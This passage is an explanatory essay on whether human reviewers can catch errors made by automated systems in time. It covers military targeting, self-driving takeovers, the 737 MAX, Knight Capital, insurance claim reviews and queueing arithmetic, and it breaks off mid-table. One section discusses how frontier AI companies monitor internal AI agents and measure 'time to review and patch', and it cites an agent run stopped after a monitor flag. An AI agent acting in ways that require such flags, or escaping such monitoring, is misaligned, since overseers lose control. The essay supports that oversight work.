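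A check after the strike could not have saved anyone in the school, but it could protect people at other sites with old entries, of which there could be many among 13,000 targets in a month. The check also depends on knowing which strikes involved AI. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" this for specific airstrikes. Without a record of this, the military cannot compare error rates with and without the software.

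### An unpublished inquiry and a revised Maven

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. Investigators began interviewing service members in March and had finished much of the work by the summer, when Central Command was reviewing the findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the document back until after the 3 November elections. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

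Satellite images, videos and the school's own website show what the building was, and the inspector general has documented the staff cuts. Until the findings come out, the account of what happened inside the targeting process depends almost entirely on unnamed officials, who described the analyst's note, the unconnected tool, Maven's recommendation and the compressed timelines. The account of the old record is more credible because several news organisations obtained similar versions of it, but the role of AI is much less certain.

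The military has already made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

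These changes address the Minab error fairly directly, since an automated search should find the kind of inconsistency that a school's website reveals. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so if an analyst resolves a warning and nobody updates the entry, the next person who uses it will face the same error. The military has published no figures on how many bad entries the new checks catch or miss.

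### Where someone could have stopped it

For most of this period, there was enough time to correct the record. The wall went up about ten years before the strike, and the analyst wrote the note more than six years before it. Linking the analyst's tool to the targeting database would probably have got the school removed from the target list, provided that someone was required to act on the information it passed on. Military experts told Semafor that a site identified as a school would have been removed.

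More time in the last two days might also have helped, depending on how reviewers used it. Another hour spent rereading the database entry would have changed nothing, but a few minutes spent searching for the site online, or a closer look at the pictures, might have been enough. According to the New York Times, the military used imagery that was seven years old. The wall, the entrances and the play area were all there by 2017, so if that report is right, even the old pictures showed signs of a school, and their age does not fully explain the mistake.

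A delay that morning could have saved lives even if nobody had found the error. The strike came at about 10.45, according to the provincial governor, an hour after the first attacks on Iran. Teachers were already calling parents to collect their children, and one father drove off with his son ten minutes before the explosions. A strike later in the day might, by luck, have hit a nearly empty building.

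The investigation could show how much the shortage of time mattered by finding out whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. If nobody did, the rush to prepare so many targets becomes a likely explanation. If someone ordered it and the school was still approved as a target, giving reviewers more time for the same check would probably not have saved the school.

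## Measuring whether people can stop an error in time

Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet tell whether the people who approved the Minab strike had enough time to find the mistake. An organisation can answer that question about its own automated decision system before anything goes wrong. The test is whether the response time, added up stage by stage, is shorter than the time to harm:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

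Noticing ends when someone realises that something may be wrong. Understanding ends when they know enough to choose a remedy, and deciding ends when someone with the authority gives the order. Acting ends only when the correction takes effect, which may be long after someone has made it. If a benefits officer cancels a false debt on Monday but the collection agency keeps taking money until Friday, the response time ends on Friday.

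### Why averages mislead

If an error does lasting damage after 60 minutes, and people take 60 minutes on average to correct one, they will correct roughly half of the errors too late. The share is exactly half if 60 minutes is the median. It is usually a little lower if 60 minutes is the mean, because a few very slow corrections raise the mean, but those few will be very late.

It is better to base the design on the slowest tenth of responses. The organisation finds the time within which nine out of ten responses are complete, and checks that this is shorter than the time to harm. Even then, one error in ten may get through. That might be acceptable when the harm is a delayed refund, but not when a patient is at risk, so more serious harms need a stricter cut-off or a safeguard that works without a person. The time to harm also varies, so the organisation should base it on the cases that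 deteriorate fastest.

It is best to time whole responses from start to finish. Adding up the slowest tenth for each stage usually gives too high a figure, because a response that is slow at one stage is often quick at another. The stage times are still useful for finding where the delay is.

### A worked example

Suppose the dizzy man in the invented hospital, whom the software put eleventh in the queue, is bleeding internally. Treatment must start within 90 minutes of the wrong ranking to prevent lasting damage. The hospital runs ten drills with an actor in the waiting room, and they take 48, 55, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 81, 93 and 128 minutes.

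The mean is 73.5 minutes, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. But nine drills out of ten took up to 93 minutes, so the hospital fails the test, and in two of the ten the patient would have suffered lasting damage. Here are the stages of a typical drill and of the slowest one:

| Stage | What has to happen | Typical drill (minutes) | Slowest drill (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone measures his blood pressure again | 35 | 80 |
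| Understand | A nurse examines him and learns what is normal for him | 10 | 13 |
| Decide | A doctor agrees to see him next | 5 | 10 |
| Act | Staff free a bay and start treatment | 20 | 25 |
| Total | | 70 | 128 |

Of the 58-minute difference between the two drills, 45 minutes came from taking longer to notice the problem. A better override button would save seconds, and a faster decision by the doctor would save a few minutes. Measuring everyone's blood pressure every 30 minutes would shorten the slowest drill to 78 minutes, if nurses kept to the schedule and the next reading showed the drop.

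### Taking back control of a car

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway but alert the driver to take over when they meet a situation they cannot handle. The takeover time runs from that alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time available.

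Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take back control. The researchers cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and understand the request.

Designing for the mean of 2.72 seconds would be dangerous. Conditions that slowed drivers on average also made their times more variable. The studies left out drivers who never responded, so the averages understate how long drivers take, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

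Takeover time also leaves out the last part of the response, between the driver touching the brake and the car slowing down. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used recordings from real roads to measure the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

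A driver who corrects later has to brake harder. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. That time starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than the car ahead by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, here 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. If the driver waits one second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres and the threshold rises to 3.3 metres per second squared.

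Most of these drivers still had enough time. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds, and the median was 2.1 seconds. But the drivers were supposed to be watching the road and had often stepped in on their own initiative. The recordings don't show how long a distracted driver would have needed to notice the danger.

Designers therefore have to add a margin to the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations to give drivers between 5 and 15 seconds in total. In the experiments it compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, counted to their first touch of the controls, and the recommended time left them another 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a request that comes too early for a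 false alarm.

A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Haste may have caused some of the crashes, but emergencies also produce both quick reactions and crashes. The review found that urgent requests went with longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. Because the results depend so much on the experiment, an organisation shouldn't rely on an average takeover time measured elsewhere.

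*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways without the driver's help. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must switch off any built-in screen she is using for something else, which should help her notice the request. If she doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", typically slowing to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start immediately after a severe failure.

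Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover, but some drivers will need more. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment without time pressure in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The rule can tolerate slow drivers because the car keeps driving during the handover and must deal with sudden dangers itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car reaches a stationary object 100 metres ahead in under three seconds, which is too little time for a request to the driver to be much use.

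### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots are far better trained than drivers, and Boeing relied on that training when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people in all.

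In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compared what the crews faced with what Boeing had expected. According to the report, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and immediately counter it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed that assumption. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the class determined how strict the safety requirements would be.

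Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the tail surface directly, without simulating a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavy and watched the nose drop. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and produced alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The real crews therefore faced several problems at once, with no indication of which to deal with first, rather than the single problem with a fairly clear remedy that Boeing had tested.

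On the Lion Air flight, the software first pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it with switches on the control wheel, and about five seconds later the software pushed again. It did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew countered each push, though the last few only partly. They noticed and acted quickly, but time ran out before they identified the fault as one they could end by cutting power to the tail motor.

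The Ethiopian crew got further. They discussed the cut-out switches soon after the second push and, according to the flight data, probably used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the power was apparently back on, and the software pushed the nose down again. This crew had probably found the remedy but ran out of time while trying to make it take full effect.

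The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. The captain used the cut-out switches, turned the power back on, saw the problem return and switched the power off for the rest of the flight. This shows that a crew could respond in time, which is a much lower standard than showing that nearly all crews would. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine how all the alerts from a fault, taken together, affect pilots' responses. It also called for displays that show crews which action to take first.

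### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital had far more time than a pilot to stop an error and still lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the morning in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

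A technician had copied new trading code to seven of eight servers but missed the last, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new customer orders happened to activate that function, which sent orders to the market but no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough. It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, and Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

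The firm could have caught the error before trading began. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. The market opened at 9.30, so staff had 89 minutes to respond, almost twice as long as the incident itself. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

Soon after trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. While searching, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated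 the old function on those servers too.

Knight's staff spent most of the time after the market opened trying to understand the fault. They could have ended the losses from new orders without understanding it, by disconnecting the system. The SEC found that they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect. With a rule for that, people can act as soon as they notice trouble and investigate afterwards. This works only where stopping is fairly safe, as it is for a broker who stops trading for ten minutes but not for a pilot in flight.

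Knight's case also shows how to set a time to harm when damage builds gradually. The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so a firm able to survive a loss of $50 million would have had roughly five minutes. The account's own limit was $2 million. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, so if they grew evenly, they passed that limit within the first second. No person could have reacted that fast, and only an automatic order limit or trading halt could have kept the account within its limit. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

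### Half an hour by design in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers decide how much time operators will have and automate whatever must happen sooner. Under Germany's 30-minute criterion, designers may not count on manual actions in the first half-hour of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for that long. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, also sets minimum times, which depend on the type of event and include separate allowances for diagnosing the problem and responding to it.

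Operators may still act earlier if they can see what to do. The rule only prevents designers from assuming that they will. This avoids the weakness in Boeing's assessment, which relied partly on a fast human response to argue that the design was safe.

The waiting period gives people time to understand what is happening, but they may still misunderstand it or interfere with the automatic systems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, as intended. Within minutes, operators cut it back because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system held too much water. An organisation that copies the nuclear rule must also consider what people might wrongly switch off during the wait.

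### Obtaining the numbers for one's own system

Staff can estimate the time to harm from past incidents and by asking the people who deal with the damage. For each kind of error, they should measure the time from the system's error to the point when it could no longer be put right. For a wrongly cancelled benefit, that point may be the day the rent is due rather than the deadline for an appeal.

Logs are the cheapest source for the response time. For every past error, staff should try to find when:

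- the system made the error
- the first sign of it appeared anywhere, even in an unread email
- a person first realised something was wrong
- someone identified the problem well enough to choose a remedy
- someone with authority ordered the correction
- the correction took effect

Most systems record the first and last of these better than the ones in between, which may exist only in messages and phone records. How the start of a correction is defined also matters. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had started before the car registered that the automation was off, so a log that timed only the switch-off would have missed the start of the correction.

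The main weakness of logs is that they contain only the errors somebody found. Errors that nobody noticed have the longest response times, so leaving them out makes responses look faster than they are, just as leaving out unresponsive drivers did in the takeover studies. If staff stop following a case after 60 minutes and nobody has corrected the error, they should record the response time as "more than 60 minutes" and count it among the slow responses.

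Drills help measure response time because the organisers know when the error began. They should include night shifts, new staff and busy periods. They should also be unannounced, since drivers in the studies by Zhang and colleagues were about half a second faster when they could see the request to take over coming. The first attempt matters most, because drivers in those studies were a second faster the second time they had to take over. Repeating a drill is good training, but averaging the repeats will make the response time look shorter than it would be in a real emergency.

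A few successful drills are weak evidence about the slowest tenth of responses. If one response in ten is too slow, ten drills will all succeed about 35 per cent of the time. With 29 drills, that chance falls below 5 per cent, assuming that the drills resemble real errors. Few hospitals could stage that many full drills, so they might rehearse the slowest stage more often and use logs for the other stages.

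Simulator trials suit errors that are too dangerous to stage for real. The NTSB's findings suggest starting with the underlying fault, such as a bad sensor or an old record, and letting it produce all its usual symptoms. Participants should also have their other work to do, because people take longer to notice an error when other cases are waiting. People may feel less at risk in a simulator and respond less urgently, so the results are better for comparing two designs than for predicting an exact response time. If the slowest responses in a simulator come only just before harm would occur, the organisation should not rely on people responding in time in practice.

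## Working out how many cases a reviewer can examine

A hospital can time its response to one bleeding patient. A benefits office or an insurer often has weeks to correct any single decision, and runs out of time only because there are so many. The basic sum is:

cases a team can examine = reviewers × minutes each ÷ minutes per case

Suppose an agency's software decides 2,000 cases a day, and four reviewers each have six hours a day to check them. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or about 43 seconds a case, which is barely enough to open the file. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can examine 240 cases, or 12 per cent. Examining all 2,000 would take 34 reviewers.

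The agency should time experienced reviewers on an ordinary mix of cases, including the phone calls, and use the average minutes per case. The average can be well above what most cases take. If eight cases in ten take three minutes each and the other two take 18 minutes each, the average is six minutes. A manager who plans on three minutes will promise twice as many reviews as the team can do.

The choice between glancing at every case and examining a few properly depends on the hit rate, the share of the system's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. Suppose a six-minute examination catches 70 per cent of errors. Examining a random 12 per cent of cases would then catch 8.4 per cent of all errors. A 43-second glance at every case might catch more if the errors are obvious, such as a claimant's age recorded as 140. It would probably do worse with errors that show up only in another record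 or a conversation, as many of Robodebt's did.

### When the queue fills up

A team that can examine 240 cases a day cannot comfortably accept that many, because cases arrive in bunches, some take far longer than others, and reviewers cannot recover the time they lose when the queue is empty. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before one of the four reviewers picks up a case. The figures below assume that the reviewers share one queue, that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of six minutes.

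| Cases arriving per day | Share of capacity | Average wait (working minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 80% | 4 |
| 216 | 90% | 12 |
| 228 | 95% | 27 |
| 238 | 99% | 147 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of cases rises by a tenth and the wait becomes about twelve times as long. Above 240 cases a day, the queue keeps growing. At 260 a day, the team falls behind by 20 cases a day and has 400 waiting after 20 working days. If arrivals then drop to 216 a day, the team can clear only 24 old cases a day and needs another 17 working days to catch up.

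Response time includes waiting, so a case that nobody considered urgent can become urgent in the queue. Reviewers can also clear a backlog by spending less time on each case, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue will mistake that for an improvement.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked whether each test or procedure was on a list the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went into a batch of denials for a doctor to sign.

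That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 30,000 hours, or 125 doctors working six hours a day for the whole two months. Even 1.2 seconds overstates the attention each claim received, because it is an average over claims signed off in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not open patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

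Hiring more doctors to review claims would have defeated the purpose of saving money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, so Cigna could save money only by not doing one.

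Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and that nobody was refused care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that PxDx used no artificial intelligence, covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and was similar to other insurers' reviews.

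Matching codes is a sensible way to find claims worth questioning, and many of the denials may have been correct. But appeals could not show how many were wrong, because few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of the people affected to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

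Two members sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of handing its duty to investigate claims to software. One of them had been refused payment for ultrasounds, and Cigna replied that ultrasounds did not typically go through PxDx. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

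The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and there is no public log of how long they spent on each case, so the dispute is unresolved.

If the officers' account is right, then, as at Minab, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it for a different check. Confirming that a target is male does not show whether the software has confused a man with a militant of the same name.

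### What hurry does to judgement

Experiments suggest that people under time pressure rely more on a machine's advice, though the effect on their accuracy is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from AI software that made real mistakes. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

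| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements changed to wrong ones after bad advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The AI made the experts significantly more accurate. The countdown had no significant effect on accuracy overall (p = 0.19), but a one-sided test of only the round without AI did find a significant effect (p = 0.045). The experts relied on the AI significantly more under the countdown (p = 0.017), but they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in about 7 per cent of cases. For this measure, a judgement counted as correct if it correctly placed the share of tumour cells above or below 25 per cent, a threshold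 that matters for genetic testing.

When experts followed bad advice, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Each group had only 19 cases and the researchers did not test the difference for significance, so further work is needed to confirm it. They also point out that pathologists usually hurry because many cases are waiting, and a countdown may not reproduce that pressure.

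In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested lay people on invented puzzles, which let them control how often the AI was wrong. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some participants saw its advice at once, and others only after giving their own answer. The researchers created time pressure with a clock and a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

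In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without time pressure. Among those who saw the advice immediately, time pressure did not significantly increase the tendency to accept wrong or second-best advice (p = 0.13), perhaps partly because people kept working quickly after the time pressure was removed. The second experiment therefore kept each of 316 people in one condition throughout, and time pressure did increase the tendency (p = 0.008). People who saw the advice immediately were still about as accurate as those who answered before seeing it, and they were faster, so Swaroop and colleagues judged immediate advice the better choice under time pressure.

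That conclusion suits a reviewer's job less well than a task where the AI is usually right and mistakes do little harm, because a reviewer has to find the cases the system got wrong. In the first experiment, the habit of working fast persisted, which suggests that an agency that cuts its reviewers' caseload should check whether they slow down.

People do not rush everything equally. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described adjusting how closely they checked the work to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. When time was short, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. This can be a reasonable way to ration attention, but it means that a hurried reviewer decides privately which cases deserve a proper look. The organisation would do better to decide that openly. (People also miss errors when they have plenty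 of time, so a lighter caseload is only part of the remedy.)

### More reviewers, fewer cases or the riskiest cases

The agency with 2,000 cases a day could hire 30 more reviewers. This is expensive and uses up some of the savings expected from automation, but it may be worth it where a wrong decision means someone loses their home. New reviewers will also need time to become useful. In the pathology experiment, the less experienced experts relied more on the AI.

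The agency could instead let the software decide fewer cases by itself, for example by allowing it to approve applications but not refuse them. If the software would refuse 10 per cent of applications, reviewers would receive 200 a day, which four people could examine with time to spare. Cigna did something similar before PxDx by paying many small claims without review. Wrongful approvals cost money, so this works best for small sums. It does not work for triage, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down.

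If the agency can do neither, its reviewers can examine the riskiest cases. Suppose the riskiest 12 per cent of cases contain half of all the errors. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of the errors they examine would correct 35 per cent of the total, about four times as many as with a random selection. The gain depends on how well the agency can identify the risky cases in advance.

The best evidence that low-risk cases can safely get less review comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 were read by two radiologists instead of one. This cut readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, with a similar rate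 of false alarms.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, because finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if radiologists were also missing more dangerous ones. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. These rates showed that the new method was no worse by the trial's criterion, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

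The MASAI trial supports giving low-risk cases less attention, but not leaving them unexamined. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and could see the software's score and the areas it marked. An agency whose reviewers never see 88 per cent of its cases is taking a much bigger risk. The trial also took place in one country's screening programme with one product.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

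A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer. The researchers then worked out which answers to accept and which, below some level of confidence, to send to a clinician:

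overall reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

They assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of their cases right, and required each combination of system and reviewers to be at least 76 per cent reliable. Under these conditions, two systems of nearly equal accuracy needed quite different amounts of review. In the table below, the accuracy of accepted answers comes from the formula, and the last row applies the results to the agency's 2,000 cases at six minutes each.

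| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated overall reliability | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reviewers needed for 2,000 cases a day | 14 | 10 |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels of confidence, and the method produced no workable cut-off short of sending every case to a person. An agency choosing between products should therefore test how reliably each one reports lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right.

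The exact gap between the two systems is less certain. Both ended up well above the 76 per cent target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin and partly because each system's confidence score can take only certain values. Chatrath and colleagues warn against comparing systems at a single target. In another pair they report, with equal accuracy, the system that ranked its errors better needed more review, 61.9 per cent against 33.9 per cent, because its nearest usable cut-off far overshot the target.

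The assumption that reviewers get 90 per cent of cases right matters at least as much. Nobody measured that rate, and the cases that reach reviewers are likely to be the hard ones. If hurried reviewers got only 70 per cent right, the estimate for Sonnet 5 would fall from about 86 to 80 per cent. Sending more cases to the same four people could lower reliability, because they would have less time for each one.

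*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the comparison as a way to measure the cost of oversight. It also explains that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the errors that the first check missed. If reviewers see only the cases that the software rates as uncertain, they will miss every error in the cases it rates as safe. The agency should therefore keep some reviews for a random sample of the cases rated as safe. Forty of the 240 daily reviews would cover 800 such cases in 20 working days. If 1 per cent of them were wrong, the sample would contain about eight errors, enough to alert the agency if reviewers examine the cases carefully.

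### Time to review and patch

AI companies face an extreme version of the same problem, because they run thousands of AI agents internally and use other AI programs to monitor them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that these companies report their "time to review and patch". This is the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix.

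OpenAI disclosed all three for one incident. Its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run was stopped two and a half hours after that. Almost 90 per cent of the total, about two hours and 48 minutes, came after the review had begun. A company that reported only how quickly someone opened the case would have appeared to respond much faster than it did.

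The time to review and patch can also show when reviewers are overloaded. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and after automated filtering people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags needing human review, clearing them at that pace would take 100 weeks. They concede that a company could speed up in an emergency. Fifty a week may also reflect how many cases Anthropic chooses to send to reviewers rather than how many reviewers could handle. But a sudden rise in the time to review and patch would show a shortage of reviewers, and Pistillo and colleagues want governments to treat it as a warning.

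Time to review is close to the response time that an agency or insurer should already be tracking. On its own, it can easily look good even when review is poor, because reviewers who sign off batches in seconds score well and errors that are never flagged aren't counted. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair it with a test that plants known flaws and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without human review.

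## Why reviewers miss errors even when they have time

Reviewers with plenty of time still approve wrong decisions. Some cannot tell that a decision is wrong, while others suspect it but defer to the software. Training may help reviewers who cannot spot the error, but it will do little for those who defer.

To find out which problem it has, an organisation needs to measure both the hit rate and the false override rate, which is the share of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who overturned every decision would correct 100 per cent of the errors.

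### Two ways to miss an error

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| False override rate | 5% | 0.8% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Right decisions wrongly changed | 45 | 7 | 270 |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 75 | 67 | 330 |

Reviewers B and C catch the same number of errors for different reasons. B can tell correct decisions from wrong ones as well as A can, but wants stronger evidence before overriding one. C can barely tell them apart, and leaves the agency with more than three times as many wrong decisions as it would have with no review.

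Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, puts numbers on this difference. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones, and zero means she overrides both equally often. The threshold measures how much evidence she wants before she overrides. A and B both have a sensitivity of 2.2, but A's threshold is 0.6 and B's is 1.3. C's sensitivity is only 0.3.

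Telling C to challenge the software more often would therefore do harm. C would have to overturn about 540 of the 900 correct decisions to catch 70 errors. B could catch 70 by objecting on weaker evidence, but would overturn another 38 correct decisions. That is worth doing if missing an error does at least 1.3 times as much harm as overturning a correct decision.

Both rates are hard to estimate from a short test. If a test contains four errors and a reviewer catches them all, the formula gives her infinite sensitivity. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent.

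A reviewer can be right to lean towards the software's answer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an automatic detector does best by requiring stronger evidence to disagree with it than to agree. How far to lean depends on who is more often right. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

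### Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

The best threshold also depends on how common errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for it, expressed as how many times likelier the evidence must be if the decision is wrong than if it is right:

best threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stake in a right decision ÷ stake in a wrong one)

The stake is the benefit of handling that kind of decision correctly plus the cost of mishandling it. If the two stakes are equal, a reviewer as sensitive as A does the least total harm with these rates:

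| Share of decisions that are wrong | Best threshold | Hit rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
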